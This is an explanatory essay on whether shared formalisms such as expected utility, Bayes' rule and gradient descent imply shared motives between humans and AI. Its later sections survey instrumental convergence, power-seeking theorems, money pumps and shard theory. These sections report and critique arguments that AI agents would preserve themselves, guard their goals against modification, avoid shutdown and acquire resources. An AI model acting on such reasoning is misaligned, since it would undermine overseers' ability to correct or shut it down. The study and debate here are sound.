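# Do Shared Formal Models of Humans and AI Systems Show Shared Motivations?

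## The question, and the three formalisms behind it

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use much of the same mathematics to describe people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Economists model a shopper as someone who picks the option with the highest expected utility, and AI researchers have built software agents to do the same. Psychologists compare people's guesses with the results of Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and some now make the same comparison with language models. Researchers also use gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train neural networks, to study human behaviour. Two systems have a formal similarity when the same equations describe both, whatever goes on inside them.

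An argument about motives can start from that overlap. In its bare form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A formalism, meaning a set of equations and the rules for using them, describes human beings.
2. The same formalism describes an AI system.
3. Human beings have certain motives.
4. So the AI system has those motives too.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. The same differential equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in a simple electrical circuit, even though the two systems have different physical mechanisms. The argument needs another premise that connects the equations with what goes on inside the two systems.

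The conclusion also needs splitting up because it can mean three things. The first is that the AI system has goals at all, in the sense that some internal state moves it towards an outcome across different situations. The second is that its goals resemble human ones. The third is that it reasons as humans do. Evidence for one need not support the others. A chess program arguably has the goal of winning, but it has no recognisably human wish, and it searches through millions of positions that no human player considers. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer can reason the same way about the same evidence while wanting opposite verdicts.

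### Expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the theory to a gambling problem. Blaise Pascal, writing to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, proposed to give each player the average sum he could expect to win. The proposal has an awkward consequence. Most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, although the average is the same, and they do not seem foolish for it. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each answered that an extra dollar brings less satisfaction the more dollars a person already has. The quantity to average is therefore the utility of the money, written u:

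EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Bernoulli suggested the logarithm as the utility function. If the sums in the example are a person's whole wealth, the certain $100 has a utility of 4.61, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 3.91 + ½ × 5.01 = 4.46. She takes the $100, and would accept any certain amount above about $87 instead of the gamble.

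Modern decision theorists usually work in the opposite direction, from choices to utilities. A utility function in this sense assigns numbers to outcomes such that the chooser's decisions maximise the expected value of those numbers. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms, a result theorists call a representation theorem.

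Economists apply the formula to purchases and investments. Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) treats expected utility as a foundation of both economics and present-day AI, and counts value functions, reward functions and loss functions among its equivalents. A loss function measures error, so minimising loss is the same as maximising its negative. Naudé also reports work by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, who modelled image-recognition networks as maximising utility minus a penalty for acquiring information. They used the model to predict the performance of 200 networks with an accuracy above 94 percent, without retraining any of them. This result is useful to engineers, but it gives little reason to think that an image classifier wants anything.

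### Bayes' rule

A chooser who faces uncertainty needs probabilities as well as utilities, and has to revise them as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and someone starts with a probability of 0.10 that it is two-headed. Three tosses then all come up heads, which happens every time with a two-headed coin and one time in eight with a fair one. The new probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.125), or about 0.47. A second person who starts at 0.50 and sees the same tosses reaches about 0.89, so the two disagree about the coin even though both applied the rule correctly.

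Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, list perception, language processing, categorisation and intuitive physics among the human abilities that psychologists have explained with Bayesian models. They also describe similar work on language models, including a study that used a simple Bayesian model of prediction to recover the priors implicit in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 about how long things last or how far they extend. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites a Bayesian account of in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. On that account, the language model uses cues in the prompt to locate a concept it acquired in training. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can help a researcher even when the system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference,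 because the deviations show what still needs explaining. The usefulness of a Bayesian model is therefore weak evidence that the system itself performs Bayesian inference.

### The gradient step

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, engineers choose a loss function and repeat a small adjustment many times:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

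The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 10, and w starts at 3. The network outputs 6, so the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, w increases from 3 to 3.8, the output rises to 7.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 5, where the loss is zero.

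Researchers use gradient descent less directly when they study people. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes how researchers who want to predict human behaviour often choose between Bayesian models and neural networks. Bayesian models make it easy to test what prior knowledge people bring to a problem, while neural networks work better on messy, naturalistic data. Gradient descent fits such a network to records of human choices, but this doesn't imply that the people learned by gradient descent. To model learning in the brain itself, neuroscientists often use the temporal-difference rule, which adjusts predictions of reward.

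### Reinforcement learning and language models

In the single-weight example, the engineer knew the correct output. Often nobody knows it, as with a good opening move in a game, but someone can still score the result. Reinforcement learning covers such cases, and Naudé describes it as the branch of AI concerned mainly with sequential decisions. The system observes its situation and acts according to its policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The environment then changes, the system receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

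A policy with one weight can illustrate the mechanism. The weight starts at 0, which the logistic function converts into probabilities of 0.5 each for going left and right. The system goes left, and the reward is 1. A simple algorithm then multiplies the step size, the reward, and one minus the probability of the action taken, and adds the result to the weight. With a step size of 1, the weight becomes 0.5 and the probability of going left rises to about 0.62. If the reward had been 0, the weight would not have changed. The reward scales the change to the policy, but the policy never takes the reward as an input. Whether a system trained this way comes to want reward is a further question.

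Developers of large language models use both sorts of training. They begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. The loss is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Gradient steps lower this loss across the whole text.

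Pretraining affects how language models behave. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by McCoy and others, who predicted from the training objective that language models would do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. In a simple decoding task, it scored 51 percent on probable sentences and 13 percent on improbable strings of words. Predicting this pattern of errors was an achievement, but the prediction concerned accuracy and had no bearing on goals.

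After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, typically on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, and each stage adjusts the weights again. The reward may come from human ratings, from a second model that imitates such ratings, or from a program that checks whether a piece of code runs or a sum is right.

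### Describing a system and changing it

Expected utility describes a pattern in choices, whereas gradient descent is the process that trains a network. An economist who fits a utility function to someone's purchases makes no claim about how that person came to choose that way. In ordinary use, a trained network answers questions with its weights fixed, and no gradient step takes place.

Researchers use Bayes' rule both to describe behavior and as a learning algorithm. A psychologist uses it to describe a subject's guesses by comparing them with Bayesian answers. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats Bayesian inference as a learning algorithm that uses data to turn a prior distribution over possible networks into a posterior one. In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, Khan and Rue (2021) use approximations to derive stochastic gradient descent, the everyday version of the gradient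 step, from Bayesian principles. Someone who calls a language model "Bayesian" could therefore mean that its answers shift with evidence as Bayes' rule requires, or that its training approximated Bayesian inference over weights, and neither claim implies the other.

Naudé equates loss with negative utility, but the loss is what the training procedure reduced. Because the two jobs are separate, equating them doesn't show whether the finished network selects its actions to reduce that loss, or anything else. In the single-weight example, the same rule would have moved the weight towards 1 instead of 5 if the correct output had been 2 instead of 10. Two learners can follow the same learning rule and end up behaving quite differently, because the rule doesn't specify what the training rewards or corrects.

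### Marr's three levels

Two systems can also be alike at one level of description and different at another. The usual vocabulary for these levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds because the rules people expect a bill to follow define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level covers the representation and algorithm the register uses, such as Arabic numerals and carrying digits from right to left. The bottom level is the physical mechanism. A child doing sums on paper may use the same algorithm as the register, though the physical mechanism is different.

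Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely, and his own research supplied an example. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for combining the images from the two eyes into a perception of depth. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first, and gave the best evidence that it uses something like the second. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when a researcher pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need.

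Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models and place both Bayesian models and the axioms of decision theory at the top level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* likewise puts probabilistic models of human cognition mainly there. If a model at that level fits both people and an AI system well, that suggests the two solve a similar problem. To show that they reason alike, a researcher would need evidence about the middle level, such as shared patterns of error.

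Gradient descent is harder to place because its level depends on what one is analysing. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) discusses an earlier analysis of Deep Q-Networks, which learn by reinforcement to choose actions from raw observations. That analysis put the learning algorithm at the middle level, which makes sense if one is studying the learning process. But the trained network has its own representations and algorithms, which researchers can now study directly. These need not resemble the procedure that produced them.

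### How well utility theory fits people

The bare argument's first premise, that the formalism describes human beings, is only roughly true of expected utility. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that show the mismatch. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) states them in terms of a prize X, which Allais set at 100 million old francs, or about $3.25 million today.

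| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | X for certain | 5X with probability 0.10, X with 0.89, nothing with 0.01 |
| Second choice | X with probability 0.11, nothing with 0.89 | 5X with probability 0.10, nothing with 0.90 |

Many people choose A, the certain prize, in the first choice and B in the second. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of X is 1, choosing A in the first requires 1 > 0.10 × u(5X) + 0.89, so u(5X) must be below 1.1. Choosing B in the second requires 0.10 × u(5X) > 0.11, so u(5X) must be above 1.1. Together, the choices violate the independence axiom, under which whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. In each row, the options share a 0.89 chance of the same result, and only that result changes between rows.

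Gneezy and colleagues put these choices to students in Nairobi. Among the 159 who considered both choices with large imaginary prizes, 46 percent violated expected utility, 38.4 percent in the direction Allais expected and 7.5 percent in the other. In the groups playing for real money, each student made only one choice, so the comparison is between groups. When the prizes were small, the share taking the safe option was 9.8 percentage points higher in the first choice than in the second. The gap was 24.1 points when the prizes were a hundred times larger, with a top prize worth four to five months of a typical participant's income. Some economists had argued the opposite, that such inconsistencies would shrink once enough money was at stake.

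Researchers dispute how general the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called it fragile, more likely to appear when payoffs are high and hypothetical and when the lotteries are presented in certain ways. There is a similar dispute about the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure sum to a gamble but switch when both probabilities are scaled down by the same factor. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that random noise in people's choices could create the appearance of this effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, responded with a stricter test, which counts a violation only when the option chosen more than half the time changes. By that test, 41 percent of 143 experimental studies show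 the effect and 7 percent show its reverse, but in McGranaghan's data the figures are 10 percent each way. The effect therefore looks real but sensitive to the sums and odds on offer.

Violating independence may not be the main way people depart from expected utility theory. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the theory's axioms on each subject separately. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as ranking options consistently and preferring better odds of a better prize.

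Prospect theory, the best-known alternative, replaces the utility of total wealth with a value for gains and losses from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value curve as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights that favor outcomes that are certain, so it can accommodate the Allais choices.

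These findings complicate the comparison with AI systems, because a system that fitted the expected utility formula very closely would to that extent be choosing unlike a person. Ku and colleagues report that language models which reason in writing before they answer make almost perfectly rational choices among gambles, judged by expected monetary value. Without that step, their choices are noisy and sometimes ignore the probabilities. When asked to predict people's choices, the models predict far more rational ones than people make. Naudé suggests that AI systems may come closer to *homo economicus*, the perfectly consistent chooser of economic theory, than to real people.

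## The view that rational agents share instrumental motives

An AI system that chose like *homo economicus* could have a utility function that ranks outcomes in any order. Some researchers argue that choosing this way would still narrow down its motives considerably, because a few things are useful for almost any goal.

*The basic AI drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system with a goal has reason to study and improve its own workings, and to clarify what it is trying to achieve, particularly when its goals conflict. *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess program that also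 has to play checkers and must choose between the two. A utility function settles such conflicts. If a win at chess is worth 3 and a win at checkers 2, and the program's chances of winning are 40 and 70 percent, the expected utilities are 1.2 and 1.4, so it should play checkers. Omohundro argued that once a system has a utility function, it will tend to protect that function from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources.

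The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five such goals, which are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

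Two imaginary programs, each running for ten days, illustrate the reasoning. One calculates 1,000 digits of pi a day, and its utility is the number of digits it finds. The other counts 50 grains of sand a day, and its utility is the number of grains it counts. If they start work at once, they will finish with 10,000 digits and 500 grains. If they instead spend the first day acquiring a second computer each, they can work at double speed for the other nine days and finish with 18,000 digits and 900 grains. Both should get the computer, although neither utility function includes computers.

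The same arithmetic applies to self-preservation and goal preservation. On its original computer, the pi program would compute 5,000 fewer digits if, after five days, someone either shut it down or rewrote it to count sand. The two outcomes are therefore equally bad by the standard of its present goal.

These results depend on the circumstances. A program with only one day left to run would achieve nothing by looking for a second computer. Bostrom adds other exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal. An agent with equally powerful competitors, or without the technology to use raw materials, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. However, even a modest goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. A program that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, because each check slightly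 raises the probability of success. It would stop only if checking had a downside or it had something better to do.

### Shared means, different ends

The thesis is about instrumental goals and does not imply that people and AI systems share any final goals. In the same paper, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI system whose only goal is to calculate pi than one with human values. The argument for shared instrumental goals also assumes that the system has goals, so it cannot be evidence that the system has them. It requires the system to be good at finding means to its ends, but not to reason in any particular way.

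Whether a goal is final or instrumental affects behaviour. People usually value survival at least partly for its own sake. A program might value survival only as a means, and then it would have no reason to survive whenever something else could do its job. Bostrom points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of one particular copy may matter little. However, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that a system with copies would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's.

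The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have objected that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. If so, an AI system could be highly intelligent without that drive. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both men among the researchers who suggest that worries about power-seeking AI may come from anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into other things.

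Bostrom accepts much of the premise. He expects even an alien to be more like us than an AI system would be, because the alien would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and offspring. But the instrumental argument doesn't rely on evolved drives. Bostrom compares the goals on his list to filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble and nobody has an urge to do. The pi program likewise gets a second computer because 18,000 is more than 10,000.

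The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that AI systems would share human greed or the desire to dominate. Bostrom notes that people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as gaining status, mates and influence. A system without those motives would seek resources only as far as they served its final goal, so human greed is a poor guide to how much it would take. Dominating others for its own sake would be a final goal, and the argument doesn't show that a system would have it.

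### Money pumps

Omohundro's argument for these goals relies on AI systems having utility functions, and one can doubt that they would. The usual answer is that a system whose choices fit no utility function will waste its resources. A money pump is a series of trades that exploits this weakness.

An agent that starts with a cup of tea and a dollar might prefer coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and be willing to pay 5 cents for each exchange.

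| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea and 5 cents | Coffee | $0.95 |
| 2 | Coffee and 5 cents | Cocoa | $0.90 |
| 3 | Cocoa and 5 cents | Tea | $0.85 |

After one cycle, the agent has its tea back and is 15 cents poorer. After twenty trades, it has no money left and is holding a cup of cocoa, which it would pay to exchange for tea if it had the money.

No utility function fits these preferences. Coffee would need a higher number than tea, cocoa higher than coffee, and tea higher than cocoa, so tea would need a higher number than itself. An agent that valued tea at 1, coffee at 2 and cocoa at 3 would make the first two trades and refuse the third. Philosophers have devised similar ways to exploit agents that violate other axioms of expected utility, including independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais choices.

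Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited only if someone is there to exploit it, such as a clever bookmaker who offers a set of bets that guarantee a loss. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little to lose from being inconsistent, and making its beliefs consistent would take effort. How much pressure an agent faces to be consistent therefore depends on its surroundings.

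### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection: even a perfect utility maximiser need not have anything we would recognise as a goal. His argument, as Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates it, involves a creature that just twitches on the ground. Make it a robot, and let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for the robot's next action. Then define its utility as follows:

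U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot's policy dictates after h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the robot twitches left, then right, then left. It scores 3, and any other sequence would score 2 or less, so the robot has maximised its utility. We can construct a utility function like this for every possible policy, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour. A separate difficulty is that many different functions can fit the same choices.

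The robot need not have any of the goals on Bostrom's list either. If random numbers drive its motors, it will do nothing to avoid damage. A robot that aimed to twitch as many times as possible would try to avoid damage, since a broken robot can't twitch, and it might well guard its power supply. An observer who saw both robots for only a minute might be unable to tell them apart.

Shah's argument also applies to the money pump. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveler ends up where she started, with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the days in Paris. The agent with the drinks might similarly enjoy variety, or prefer that exact sequence of trades to all others.

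Calling the trades a loss therefore assumes that the agent has preferences over outcomes, here the drink and the money it ends up with, and not over whole histories. The instrumental argument needs the same assumption. A second computer is useful to the pi program because the program's utility depends on how many digits it finds, not on how it finds them. A program whose utility depended on carrying out one fixed sequence of steps would have no use for the extra machine.

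Other evidence may support the assumption. Customers pay for AI systems that get results, and training that grades systems on results favours those that steer towards them. But these are facts about developers and their methods, and they cannot be derived from a theorem about utility.

Grace accepts that every behaviour is logically consistent with utility maximisation. She replies that the argument doesn't show which behaviour is likely, and that this depends on what is going on inside the system. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars look the same from the outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees where to go.

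Her example of an AI system is an assistant that offers to buy a gym membership at $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user would pay $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. The assistant probably wants both a good membership and low spending, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, though it could have wanted that exact sequence. If its weighting is inconsistent, it has a reason, by its own standards, to correct itself. Its developers have a similar reason to correct it, and rivals that waste less may outcompete it.

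Grace also argues that a system that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen will probably correct this by settling on a figure in between, such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. Its goals will stay roughly the same, and it will pursue them more effectively because its choices no longer undermine each other. She concludes that pressure towards consistency is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

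She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also grants that the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it, and whether language models have anything like preferences is a matter for experiment. Her reply makes Shah's twitching robot an unlikely product of ordinary development, but it relies on assumptions about the system's internal workings that utility theory leaves out.

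### Incomplete preferences

The representation theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern assumes completeness, which means that given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

A woman who prefers neither a career as a violinist nor one as a surgeon may have an incomplete preference. If she were indifferent between them, an extra $500 a year as a violinist would make her prefer that career. But she may well still have no preference, even though she would rather be a violinist with the $500 than without it. She then has a preferential gap between the two careers, which no utility function can represent, because if they had the same utility, the extra money would make one of them better.

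Someone could try to exploit her. She starts with the better-paid violin job. She might swap it for the surgeon's job, since she doesn't prefer either, and later swap that for the violin job without the extra $500. She would then have lost $500 a year for nothing. But the agent with the drinks preferred each trade, while this woman's preferences don't force her to make either swap. Thornley suggests she could protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the worse-paid violin job after giving up the better-paid one, and remain a surgeon. He argues that this policy blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences without making the agent act against any preference it has. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can plan ahead.

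Thornley adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness. An agent with a strict cycle, such as the one with the drinks, is still exploitable, but avoiding such cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility.

Critics have replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that an informal summary can fairly omit some of them. If an agent already has complete and transitive preferences, a theorem connects avoiding needless losses with expected utility. Some also regard Thornley's point as a version of Shah's, that the mathematics describes agents with preferences and cannot show that a system has any. Neither reply shows that an advanced AI system would have complete preferences, so Thornley seems to be right on the central point.

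His point weakens instrumental convergence less than it weakens the claim that advanced systems must maximise expected utility. A single program might want both digits of pi and counts of sand, and have no way to trade one against the other. It would still have a reason to get the second computer, as long as it preferred more of both to less of both. But a program with a preferential gap between continuing to run and shutting down would have no preference that gave it a reason to resist a shutdown.

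### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues set out to prove a form of instrumental convergence mathematically. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. They define the power of a state s as follows:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite.

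Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so that state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent with more options has more power in this sense. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

The theorems then compare the actions that different reward functions make optimal. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in one of three states: shut down, in a library, or in a workshop. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. If there were a thousand final states besides shutdown, shutdown would get the highest reward in only about one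 assignment in a thousand.

The paper generalises this kind of count. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the environment has certain symmetries, the action that leads to the larger set of options is best under at least as many shuffles as the action that leads to the smaller set. They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who survives can reach thousands of situations that a dead player cannot. Most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism on the grounds that the tendency comes from the layout of the environment.

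The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems rarely learn optimal policies, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant information. They expect the main conclusions to still hold in these cases, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also grant that developers try to choose good reward functions, so some reward functions are more likely than others.

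The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the counts are little help in predicting what any given agent will do. An agent that gets its highest reward from shutting down will shut down, whatever agents with shuffled rewards would do. The counts also depend on how a modeller divides up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had five states in the example above, it would contain five of the seven places to end up, and the agent would go there under five-sevenths of the assignments.

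Thorstad thinks that either response to this case is a problem for the theorems. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers could keep them harmless by telling them about it. If agents would instead treat the dream states as one because they are so similar, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown.

### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis under assumptions that favour it. He grants that a superintelligent system would have desires and treats them as drawn at random from all possible desires. He then works out which choices those desires would make rational.

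In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely to be the rational one. Biases appear when there are three or more acts, or when one choice leads to another. The system is somewhat more likely to choose an act whose outcome is fairly certain. An uncertain act mixes good and bad outcomes, so its expected utility tends towards the middle. A more certain act is therefore more often the best on offer, and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or improving one's own intelligence generally makes outcomes more certain. Self-improvement may well make them less certain, since the system can't be sure what it will choose afterwards.

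He does find a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the system can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose the first prize. It compares the one possible outcome of changing its desires with the better of the two possible outcomes of keeping them. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

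A similar calculation gives a bias towards having more choices later. If a system with random desires can take one prize now or wait and choose among four others, the first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the system will usually wait. This agrees with the pattern that Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, the system can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so a system with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger.

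Gallow also questions Bostrom's inference that if something would be useful to an agent, the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. A system that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by acquiring resources. Thorstad makes a related point about conflicting values. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

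Despite these objections, Gallow thinks the thesis contains "some grains of truth", though too few to show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he doubts that the claim is very useful for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without substantive information about its final goals. He thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

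## The view that similar learning produces similar values

In his argument, Bostrom takes an agent's final goals as given and works out which means would serve them, leaving open where those goals come from. In 2022, Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, and Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, proposed shard theory to explain where human goals come from. They think people's values grow out of a general learning process and a fairly simple set of inborn rewards. Developers train AI systems with processes that look similar, so how people come to care about things may be evidence about what a trained system will care about.

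### How a baby comes to value juice

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, the local connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start out more or less random, so most of what the cortex does has to be learned. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense or think next and adjusts when the prediction fails. Over time this builds a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what leads to what. Third, genes fix some simple reward circuits deeper in the brain. When one fires, it strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward, making them more likely in similar situations.

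The first assumption conflicts with the idea that evolution encoded each of our values in our genes. An engineer can't easily find the part of a trained neural network that represents trees, because training could have put it almost anywhere. Turner and Pope think the same difficulty applies to encoding a fear of death in genes. A child learns the concept of death after birth, in no predictable part of the cortex, so no inherited circuit could connect to it in advance. But genes can build a circuit that responds to something as simple as sugar on the tongue.

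Their main example is a baby with such a circuit, which produces a reward when she is hungry and tastes something sweet. One day she happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens whatever in her brain led to the sip, and after some repetition she reaches by reflex for a pouch in the middle of her view. She can't yet do anything about a pouch behind her.

Later, she knows enough about the room to represent juice she can't see. She happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by reflex. This time the reward also strengthens turning around in situations where she represents the juice as behind her. After many such episodes, her knowledge of the world guides what she does. She also begins to plan crudely, because she has already learned to predict the results of her movements, and plans that end in juice bring a reward.

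By now, many separate processes in the baby's brain push her towards juice. Turner and Pope call this collection a shard. Similar past rewards strengthened these processes, which are most active in situations like those where the rewards occurred. Turner and Pope define a value as any influence on decisions that depends on context in this way, so an adult's weakness for doughnuts counts as one. The baby's first reflex would hardly count as a goal, because it moves her towards juice in only one kind of situation. The later shard is closer to being a goal, because it can steer her plans from anywhere in the room.

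### Why she values juice and not reward

The baby might instead have come to want her sugar circuit to fire. Turner and Pope argue that this is unlikely, because reward strengthens only the processes that helped to bring it about. Suppose each reward adds 0.1 to the strength of every such process. A process that amounts to "if there is juice, grab it" helped to bring about every sip, so after twenty sips it has gained 2. A process that amounts to "if this will set off my reward circuit, do it" has gained nothing, because the baby doesn't know she has a reward circuit and so never acted on that thought.

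The difference matters when she grows up and learns some neuroscience. She could then predict that a wire in her brain would stimulate the sugar circuit far more than juice does. But her juice shard responds to the prospect of juice, and people with such wires would drink less of it, so the shard influences her against getting one. Turner and Pope describe shards as "bidding" for and against plans, but they mean this as a metaphor, since they think most shards are no more like agents than a thermostat is. They accept that people can also come to value pleasant experiences for their own sake.

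In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner applied the same reasoning to AI systems. He predicts that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that reward is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes while reward changes the network. When a developer rewards a robot for picking up trash, Turner describes the reward as strengthening the parts of the network that recognise trash, look for it and put it away, rather than as a measure of how good a tidy room is.

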